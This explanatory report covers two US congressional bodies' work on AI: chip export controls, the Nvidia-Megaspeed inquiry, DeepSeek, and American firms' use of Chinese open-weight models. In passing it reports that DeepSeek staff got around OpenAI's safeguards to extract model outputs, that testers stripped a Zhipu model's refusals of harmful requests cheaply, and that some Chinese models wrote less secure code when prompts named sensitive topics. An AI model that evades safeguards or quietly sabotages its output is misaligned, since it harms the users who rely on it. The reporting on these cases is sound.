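# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the House Select Committee on the CCP on Artificial Intelligence

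## What are the commission and the select committee, and how are they connected?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission ("the commission") and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party ("the select committee") are two bodies of the US Congress that work mainly on the risks China poses to the United States. The commission is an advisory panel of outside experts that dates from 2000. The select committee is made up of members of the House of Representatives, which created it in 2023 to investigate the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), China's ruling party. Neither body can pass laws or change regulations.

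The commission and the select committee both treat artificial intelligence as central to the rivalry between the United States and China, and both want tighter limits on China's access to American chips. In 2024 the commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats humans across all cognitive domains. The select committee has investigated the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the American chip designer Nvidia. The two bodies have different legal foundations, and the select committee may not exist in February 2027.

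### The commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 October 2000, in the annual defence authorisation act. The commission was partly a concession to lawmakers who distrusted Congress's decision earlier that year to give China permanent normal trade relations. The statute, reproduced in the commission's *Charter*, requires it to monitor, investigate and report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security.

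The majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House each choose three of the twelve commissioners. Commissioners serve terms of about two years, and the leaders can reappoint them. Each party normally holds two of those four leadership posts, so the seats split evenly between the parties whoever wins an election, and a vote on party lines would end in a tie.

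Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defence, chairs the commission for its 2026 report, and Mike Kuiken, who worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years, is vice chair. The Senate's Republican leader chose Schriver, and its Democratic leader chose Kuiken. According to the commission's *Commission Members* page, Kuiken also sits on a national security advisory council at Anthropic, an American AI company with an interest in how Washington treats its Chinese competitors. The page lists ten commissioners, five chosen by each party's leaders. One of them, Chris Slevin, was chief of staff at the Commerce Department, which writes the US rules on chip exports.

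The commission can hold hearings, take testimony under oath and seek information from the Defense Department, the CIA or any other federal agency. The statute does not let it issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents), so a chip company can decline to talk to it.

The commission's main product is a report to Congress, due by 1 December each year in both classified and unclassified form. The law lists eleven subjects that every report must cover, from weapons proliferation to the safety of imported food. AI is not one of them, but the commission covers it under listed subjects such as China's military modernisation, the transfer of advanced technology and the adequacy of US export control laws. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has ten chapters, including one on China's attempt to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from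 chips to finished models. Each report includes recommendations for Congress, the president or both, but the statute does not require either to act on them.

### The select committee

When Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, China policy was divided among its committees on foreign affairs, armed services, intelligence, trade and more. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, had argued that a separate panel would help to coordinate them. During the debate on creating it, he recalled the diplomat George Kennan's 1946 warning about the Soviet Union and called the CCP "an even greater test" (Gallagher, 2023, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States*). The House approved the panel the same day, 10 January, with 146 Democrats voting for it (Goddard, 2023, *House Democrats Back New Select Committee on China*).

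The House resolution that created the select committee, *H. Res. 11* (2023), gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". Bills normally go to a standing committee, which debates them, amends them and reports them to the full House. The select committee can do none of this. Its members can sponsor bills under their own names, and the committee can send proposals to the standing committees, but it has to persuade them to act. On export controls, it mainly has to persuade the Foreign Affairs Committee.

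In most other respects, the select committee has the powers of a standing committee. It can hold public hearings and issue subpoenas, so it can compel companies to provide testimony and documents, which the commission cannot do. The resolution also lets it study the sources and methods of US intelligence agencies where they relate to its subject.

The select committee first had 16 seats, but the House soon raised the limit to 24. The Speaker appoints every member, eleven of them after consulting the minority leader. In the present Congress, the committee has 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Gallagher was chairman until he left Congress in April 2024, when John Moolenaar of Michigan took over. Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024) placed the change just after the committee's biggest success, a law to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the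 video app. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party, until January 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he stepped down while running for the Senate and that Ro Khanna of California replaced him.

The committee's task has also changed. The 2023 resolution told it to look into the status of the CCP's economic, technological and security progress. When the House re-established the committee in January 2025, it asked for recommendations on countering the party's threats and added ideological threats to the list. The new mandate assumes that the party is a threat, while the original left room for a neutral assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) sets out both mandates.

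The committee has no bills of its own, so it works by publicising what it finds. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credited it with making Wall Street and Silicon Valley warier of investing in China, and with getting the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages for goods made with forced labour. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since opinion in Washington was hardening in the same years. AI is one of the committee's many interests. The ten most recent hearings on the Select Committee on the CCP's *Hearings* page run from July 2025 to September 2026, and one has AI in its title: "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", on 16 April 2026. Others dealt with cars, medicines, minerals and Taiwan. The committee also does some of its work in private. Its leaders and those of Foreign Affairs were due to question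 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors on 1 December, according to Political Wire's *House Intel Removed From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

| | Commission | Select committee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, October 2000 | House resolution of January 2023; House rules package of January 2025 |
| Members | Up to 12 outside experts; four party leaders pick three each | Up to 24 members of the House; the Speaker appoints all, 11 after consulting the minority leader |
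| Powers | Hearings, sworn testimony, requests to federal agencies; no subpoena power in its statute | Hearings and subpoenas; no authority to act on bills |
| Products | Annual report with recommendations, staff research | Investigative reports, letters, hearings, policy recommendations |
| Lifespan | No end date | Ends with each Congress unless the House renews it |

### What happens to the select committee in January 2027

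The commission was created by an act of Congress, so abolishing it would take another act, although it needs funding every year. The select committee exists under an order that the House attached to its own rules, and such orders expire with the Congress that adopted them. The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless the new House renews the committee, both the committee and its power to compel testimony will end then.

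Democrats won the House in November 2026, so they will decide whether to keep the select committee. Gregory Meeks, the likely chair of Foreign Affairs, wants to move its work into his own committee, which he considers ready to oversee the administration's China policy. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported his position on 22 November in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Moolenaar had already asked for the select committee to continue. In a Select Committee on the CCP press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), he cited the "high-stakes technology competition in AI" and called the next two years critical. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has said only that he will talk to the incoming committee leaders. Democrats had not made a decision as of early December.

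Two people outside Congress, Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel, make the fullest case for renewing the select committee. Doshi worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and Wessel was one of the commission's original members. *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, their 19 November essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, concedes that the committee has no jurisdiction and overlaps with other committees. But they argue that each standing committee sees only its own part of China policy, and that the select committee is the only China body in the legislative branch made up entirely of members of Congress. They also think it has helped that the committee doesn't write bills, since it gave others a head start on rules for American investment in China, the customs exemption for small parcels, and the BIOSECURE Act, which is aimed at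 Chinese biotechnology companies.

But they want a renewed committee to spend more time on human rights, alliances and rebuilding American industry, and they count AI among the problems that cannot be solved without China. A Democratic Speaker would name the chair and most of the members, so renewal could change what the committee argues for even if its powers stay the same. The commission does not face a similar change, because leaders of both parties will again make its next appointments.

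### Links between the two

Direct cooperation between the two bodies is thinly documented. What there is runs through individuals.

Jonathan Stivers is the clearest example of a link between the two bodies. He was a commissioner in 2017 and 2018, later served as staff director for the select committee's Democratic minority, and is now a commissioner again, with a term that runs to the end of 2027. He has one of the twelve votes on what the commission recommends. He can carry ideas and contacts between the two bodies, but his roles do not show that either body has shaped a particular position of the other.

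Testimony is a weaker link between the two bodies. Roger Robinson, a former chairman of the commission who had left it long before, appeared before the select committee in May 2023 at a hearing called "Leveling the Playing Field". He described how American investors' money reaches companies tied to the Chinese state and military. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Former Reagan NSC Senior Director Testifies Before House China Select Committee* presents him first as an adviser to the coalition, a lobby for domestic producers, and as a former official in the Reagan White House. Wessel's essay is similar evidence, because it is a public endorsement of the select committee by someone who no longer speaks for the commission.

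The commission and the select committee have no known joint report, and there is no well-documented case of a serving commissioner testifying to the select committee or of a select committee member appearing before the commission. The select committee's Democrats announced a joint event for 15 September 2026 with Khanna and Jim McGovern, ranking member of a separate body, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which follows human rights and the rule of law. Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026) called it a "shadow hearing", an unofficial session that the minority party holds without the chairman.

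The more important connection may be who chooses their members. The Speaker and the House minority leader pick six of the twelve commissioners and also determine who sits on the select committee. Jeffries, for example, reappointed Stivers to the commission. The two bodies can therefore recommend the same thing without one having persuaded the other. Both draw on a small group of China specialists in Washington and answer to leaders who already agree on much.

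### Terms in the AI debate

Most of what the two bodies recommend on AI concerns export controls, the US rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Chips matter because they supply compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models. A country that cannot buy the best chips or make its own has to manage with less compute or find it elsewhere.

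A Chinese company can rent time on American chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. This is called remote access. Because no chip enters China, a rule that covers only shipments to China does not apply.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Export rules can't undo that release. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute with China is over developers who distill a competitor's model without permission, which gives them some of the benefit of that competitor's compute without buying the chips.

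## What has each body done about exports of AI chips to China?

The current export controls on AI chips date from 2022, and Chinese buyers have found ways around them. The commission has told Congress how it would rewrite the rules. The select committee has backed bills, objected to particular sales and, with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned the head of Nvidia under oath. The two bodies differ most clearly over whether Chinese companies should be able to rent chips they cannot buy.

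### The commission's 2025 proposals

The tenth recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress to strengthen BIS. For many items, BIS now decides on licences with a "presumption of denial", which means officials expect to refuse but an applicant can still persuade them. The commission's broadest change would replace this with a "policy of denial". Breaking Defense (2025) explained that BIS would then bar exports of certain chips that it judged potentially harmful to national security. Companies would have much less room to argue for an exception. The change would reach well beyond AI chips, because it would cover every item now under the presumption, including technology for companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations.

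For powerful chips that BIS does not prohibit, the commission proposed replacing a "sell" model with a "rent" model. BIS would set a performance threshold, and Chinese customers could use chips above it only through the cloud. The cloud provider would keep the hardware, so customers could not pass it on to the Chinese military, and the provider could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Providers would have to verify customers' identities and report suspected military use or espionage to BIS. But a front company may pass an identity check, and a customer keeps any model it has trained even after losing access to the chips.

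The commission also asked Congress to make BIS use its existing powers to require tracking technology for advanced chips. It wanted rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on a Treasury programme for financial crime. Insiders are better placed than customs officers to expose the shell companies and false paperwork that smugglers often rely on.

The commission separately recommended merging BIS with the offices that run US sanctions. It expected the merger to take years and presented its proposed changes to BIS as the more urgent remedy.

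### The compute gap and the 2026 proposal

A year later the commission wrote that China's "gap in compute is substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US report*). It found that chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind those of the American companies Nvidia and AMD. It also found that China is behind in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and software.

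The software weakness makes "largely" harder to defend, because Nvidia had spent years building CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, before the controls began in 2022. Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls. A gap in compute also may not produce an equal gap in the quality of AI models, because developers can make up for some missing chips with better methods.

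Chinese military buyers seem to prefer Nvidia. 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, cites procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which units linked to the People's Liberation Army sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for work that included nuclear simulation. These records don't prove that the chips were delivered, but 吳 also reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently obtained H200s and rented computing power.

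The commission's new proposal in 2026 rests on scarcity. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes a plan to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the controls. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not displace manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The certificate would cover three inputs:

- advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips
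- high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor
- advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit.

Every such chip for a Chinese customer uses some of each. When these inputs are scarce, an exporter would struggle to sign the certificate honestly, so the rule would work almost like a ban. When they are plentiful, the exporter could sign easily, regardless of how the buyer planned to use the chips. The certificate could therefore add to a security review but not replace one. It would also matter little if BIS adopted the policy of denial from 2025, because few sales would be left to certify.

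### The select committee's report and bills

The select committee has opposed several specific chip sales. In July 2025 it wrote to the Commerce Department about the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within US limits for China. The Select Committee on the CCP (2025) pointed to reports that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had used H20s to train a large AI model. It argued that the training almost certainly needed more than 200 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), or about 4,550 H20s. That is enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules, which restrict exports for such machines even when each chip is legal to sell.

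President Trump instead allowed Chinese companies to buy the more powerful H200 in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported. Moolenaar objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked for a briefing by 15 January, according to MLex's *Chair of US select committee on China sends letter raising concerns* (2025). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in China in the third quarter of 2026. It stopped shipping them in November.

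The committee made its wider case in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published on 16 April 2026, the day of its hearing on AI theft. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) covered the report that morning. According to the committee, Chinese companies buy what US rules allow, including chipmaking machines. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the top customers of leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The committee alleges that China relies on "sophisticated smuggling networks" for restricted chips. It also accuses Chinese developers of using "industrial-scale fraud", meaning distillation without permission, to extract abilities from American AI models. Moolenaar said at the hearing that this mix of purchase and theft occurs at every layer of the technology, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America.

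The smuggling claim has support outside the Select Committee. A Senate Banking Committee letter to Nvidia lists Justice Department cases from November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026, including one against an alleged smuggling network. The cases show that prosecutors take the problem seriously, but not how much smuggling occurs.

According to Whitford (2026), in *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race*, the select committee argued that several bills already before Congress could help to keep the American lead. By November its chairman was pressing for four:

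- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The House passed it in January 2026.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
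- The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools and aims to bring allied countries' controls into line with American ones.

None of the four had become law by 4 December. Moolenaar wanted all of them in the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes nearly every year and which often includes measures that might fail alone. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

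### The Nvidia and Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. The inquiry concerns whether any of those chips went to China and what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed.

On 5 November 2026, Moolenaar and the chairmen of the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, asked Jensen Huang to brief them on 18 November. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) alleges that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, is "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset". US officials suspect her of spying, but Beijing denies that she has links to its intelligence services. Jensen Huang has said that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information.

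The chairmen wrote again on 12 November, after Huang had left his post (Nvidia later reinstated him). They also asked to hear from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), the chairmen called the case a prime example of why Congress should put the four chip bills into the defence act.

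On 1 December, Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 11 hours before both parties' leaders on the select committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his opening statement, in which he said that he believed Nvidia had complied with every export control law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

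Members asked Huang how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and for how much, whether the company had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it, and why the sales had stopped. He did not know or could not recall, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority. The summary leaves out his estimate of the sales. In the full transcript he put them at "a few billion dollars", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*. Huang also said that he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations", and that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks.

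Huang softened his position on smuggling in general. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath, he did not deny that smuggling had occurred and called it a "complex problem", but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark.

Moolenaar and Mast published the 253-page transcript on 4 December and accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. In the interview, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times. Those answers are not evidence of where the chips went, though they may count against his candour or his grip on the company. More direct evidence came in late November, when journalists reported that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The interview did not establish whether those chips had come through Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee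 on 3 December that Nvidia was still investigating.

### Remote access

The commission's 2026 report found that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in places such as Malaysia. On 16 November, two days before the report came out, the Commerce Department issued a rule against the practice.

The Commerce Department's rule is meant to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities from using advanced American AI chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). It therefore aims to control who uses the chips, not only where exporters ship them.

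In the same press release, Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. Four days earlier, he had asked for the Remote Access Security Act. The new rule does not make that bill redundant, because a later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Trump's decision on the H200 had already shown how quickly chip policy can change.

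The commission's 2025 rental proposal partly conflicts with this approach. It would have BIS create a "license exception" for renting cloud access to "entities in countries of concern", which include China. A licence exception lets a company that meets set conditions go ahead without applying for a licence. An approved Chinese customer could therefore routinely rent powerful chips, which is the kind of access the November rule is meant to block.

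But the commission wanted identity checks and reports of suspicious use, and it limited the rental model to chips "not designated as prohibited for export", so it was not defending the trade that the rule restricts. BIS could reconcile the rule with the commission's proposal by exempting vetted customers. The proposal would be harder to reconcile with Moolenaar's position, because he wants to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands, while the commission's 2025 plan accepted that Chinese companies would use some of them under supervision.

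### Chip tracking, from proposal to bill

Both bodies support location tracking for AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members, including Moolenaar, introduced a companion bill the same month. The commission recommended tracking technology that November, so its recommendation cannot have inspired the bill. The commission did not necessarily take the idea from the bill either, because researchers and officials had already been discussing it for some time.

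The commission thought BIS could require tracking under its existing powers if Congress told it to, whereas the bill would put the requirement in law. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee was expected to vote on a tracking bill and that Nvidia opposed such measures. On 12 November the three chairmen asked for the Chip Security Act to be included in the defence act, and on 4 December Moolenaar and Mast were still calling for export control legislation before the end of the year.

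Nvidia has meanwhile built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate, Huang (2026) said that the company had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. The dispute is now less about whether to monitor chips than about who should do it and whether the law should require it.

### Do the controls work?

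Huang's case against tighter controls starts with market share. He told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei and write software for its chips, and their money then pays for Huawei's next design. On this view, the controls delay China for a few years and help create a stronger competitor. The controls also cost American companies sales. Nvidia says they have largely pushed it out of China's market for AI data centre chips.

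The main reply is the commission's finding of a compute gap. If Chinese chips were good enough, army units and sanctioned universities would have less reason to seek Nvidia's. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC still trail foreign companies in most of the equipment needed to make the best chips, so Huawei cannot simply turn extra orders into better chips. Washington is also only partly responsible for Nvidia's lost sales, because Beijing left the company uncertain for months after Trump approved exports of the H200.

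Leaks are a more awkward problem for supporters of the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is around a million chips, if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) blames Washington for protecting loopholes and calls on Congress to act, and the select committee agrees. The size of the leak suggests that better enforcement could still make a large difference, though a sceptic could conclude that the controls mostly enrich smugglers.

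Much then depends on how valuable a delay is. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as central to the debate. Even a year's delay could matter a great deal if that process makes a lead grow, but it matters much less if Chinese developers can catch up whenever they get enough chips. In that case, the lost sales and the boost to Huawei matter more. Rhodium thinks Washington is likely to settle somewhere between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing, which would leave both the controls and the leaks partly in place.

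## What has each body found about DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones despite the export controls. The select committee and the commission have both tried to explain how Chinese developers made so much progress with fewer chips. The select committee stresses copying from American companies, while the commission's staff put more weight on China's choice to give models away and use them across its industry.

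### DeepSeek Unmasked

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's senior Democrat, together released the committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. They accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and using restricted Nvidia chips.

The data claim is the best supported, because DeepSeek's own privacy policy says that it stores user data in China. The app collects chat histories, device details and the way a person types, and Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state. The committee also cited the cybersecurity firm Feroot Security, which found code in DeepSeek's login page linking it to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that US regulators kept out of the American market in 2019. The committee's summary says that DeepSeek "funnels" data through this infrastructure, but the body of the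 report acknowledges that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed". The finding applies only to DeepSeek's app and website, since a company can run the model's weights on its own servers without sending its users' chats to DeepSeek.

The committee cited outside reporting that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. It also compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT and Claude, and found that DeepSeek refused to answer or repeated party positions where the American models gave more balanced replies. The Republican press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), overstated the figure as "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", which would include answers on nonpolitical topics. The Democratic release left the figure out.

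According to the House Select Committee, DeepSeek censors through a filter that deletes some answers before they appear and through biases built into the model itself. An American company that downloads the weights avoids the app's filter, but the model keeps any bias from training.

The committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models. American AI companies told it in meetings that they had "high confidence" in this, and OpenAI gave details in writing. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that it recognised its models' phrasing in R1. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases. The committee relied heavily on information from OpenAI, which could see how customers used its service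 but also competes with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers denied part of the allegation in the peer-review file that *Nature* published with their R1 paper in September 2025. They said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web.

The two parties described this finding differently. The Republican release says DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The Democratic one, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says it "was likely trained using" such material, which is closer to the report's judgement. The word "unlawfully" is also doubtful, because the rule the committee quotes comes from OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime.

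Later evidence supports the committee's broader suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a September 2026 advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The advisory makes the charge against DeepSeek more plausible, but does not establish how much R1 relied on OpenAI's models.

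The evidence on chips was weaker. The committee wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips. It relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 of them: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee called tens of thousands of these "currently restricted", but DeepSeek did not necessarily break the law to get them, because Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the US rules of the time. The H100s are harder to explain, because the October 2022 controls covered that chip almost as soon as it went on sale. DeepSeek says it trained R1 on 512 H800s.

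The Republican release also accused Nvidia of "Corporate Complicity" for designing a chip to fit under the limits, while the Democratic release did not. Designing a product to comply with a rule is legal, and Huang has since defended Nvidia's compliance under oath.

Most of the committee's recommendations concerned chips, but it also proposed that federal agencies stop buying Chinese AI models or using them on government devices. CyberScoop summed up the advice as strengthening controls "while also preparing for a future where those efforts fail".

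### The joint report on American users

A year later the select committee turned from DeepSeek to the American companies that use Chinese models. In April 2026, it and the House Homeland Security Committee opened an investigation by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees later added the delivery company DoorDash. They collected documents and written answers from all three, held briefings with them, and reviewed internal evaluations of the models. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, cybersecurity executives and academics.

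The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published the result, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. There is no sign that Democrats joined it. The two Republican chairmen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, wrote the foreword, and the select committee's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), announced the report in their names. The report lacks the joint backing that *DeepSeek Unmasked* had, though Democrats did not necessarily disagree with its findings.

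The committees made five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but this is hard to track because a download requires no contract with the developer. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. In the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
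- Much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. American companies also sell Chinese labs training data, worth about $500 million a year according to a Forbes report that the committees cite.
- Beijing uses open release to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI, and developers have begun to cash in. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
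- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The evidence from companies shows heavy use of Chinese models more clearly than it shows dependence on them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately.

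That complicates the chairmen's main comparison. They warn of a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through rural American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Software is usually easier to replace than equipment on thousands of towers. The chairmen reply that models are harder to trace, because a developer can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere had similarly built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

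The committees also accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if a company hosts the model on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The strongest accusation about user data against DeepSeek's app therefore does not apply to Airbnb's use of Qwen.

The committees' most alarming example concerns Zhipu (also called Z.ai), a Chinese developer on the Entity List. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The American developer judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered, five months earlier, too dangerous for general release. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks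 so far. The model initially refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers reduced that to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400.

A competitor made this complaint, but NIST's assessment supports it. The problem differs from that of Airbnb's chatbot because stopping American companies from using Zhipu's model would not stop a criminal from downloading it. The committees point to attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

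The committees' 12 recommendations fall into five groups, which aim to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. The proposals include a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal use.

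Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, backed the diagnosis in Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, saying companies would always put lower costs ahead of security. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest, but the cost is real, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index of ability in January 2026 at a quarter of the price.

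### Two Loops

In March, a working paper by Ngor Luong, a senior policy analyst at the commission, had offered a different explanation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China gains from two cycles that feed each other. The paper is not backed by a vote of the commissioners.

The digital loop starts when a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights. Developers download them, adapt the model to a particular task and often publish the result, which other labs then build on. Better models attract more users. ByteDance, for instance, adapted a Qwen model into a small video-captioning model that became the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in late 2025. By the end of that year, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Labs that build on each other's work can avoid the cost of training a base model, which matters most when chips are scarce.

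The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer trains an open model further on data from its own production line, then puts it to use. This produces more data, which improves the model and lets it take on harder jobs. In one factory in Guangdong, AI that analyses footage from 5G cameras has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

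Chip controls do little about this second loop. They make it harder to train a frontier model, but adapting a small model takes only a fraction of the compute, and a manufacturer can run it on modest hardware in the factory. The base model is already public, and the new data comes from Chinese machines.

Luong gives a clearer account of how this could work than of how much it matters. One factory's savings are small, and she does not measure how far factory data has improved Chinese models in general. A downloaded model does not automatically send data back to its developer, so the data may stay with the manufacturer. Small models also get much of their ability from larger ones, so limits on frontier training could eventually slow the physical loop too.

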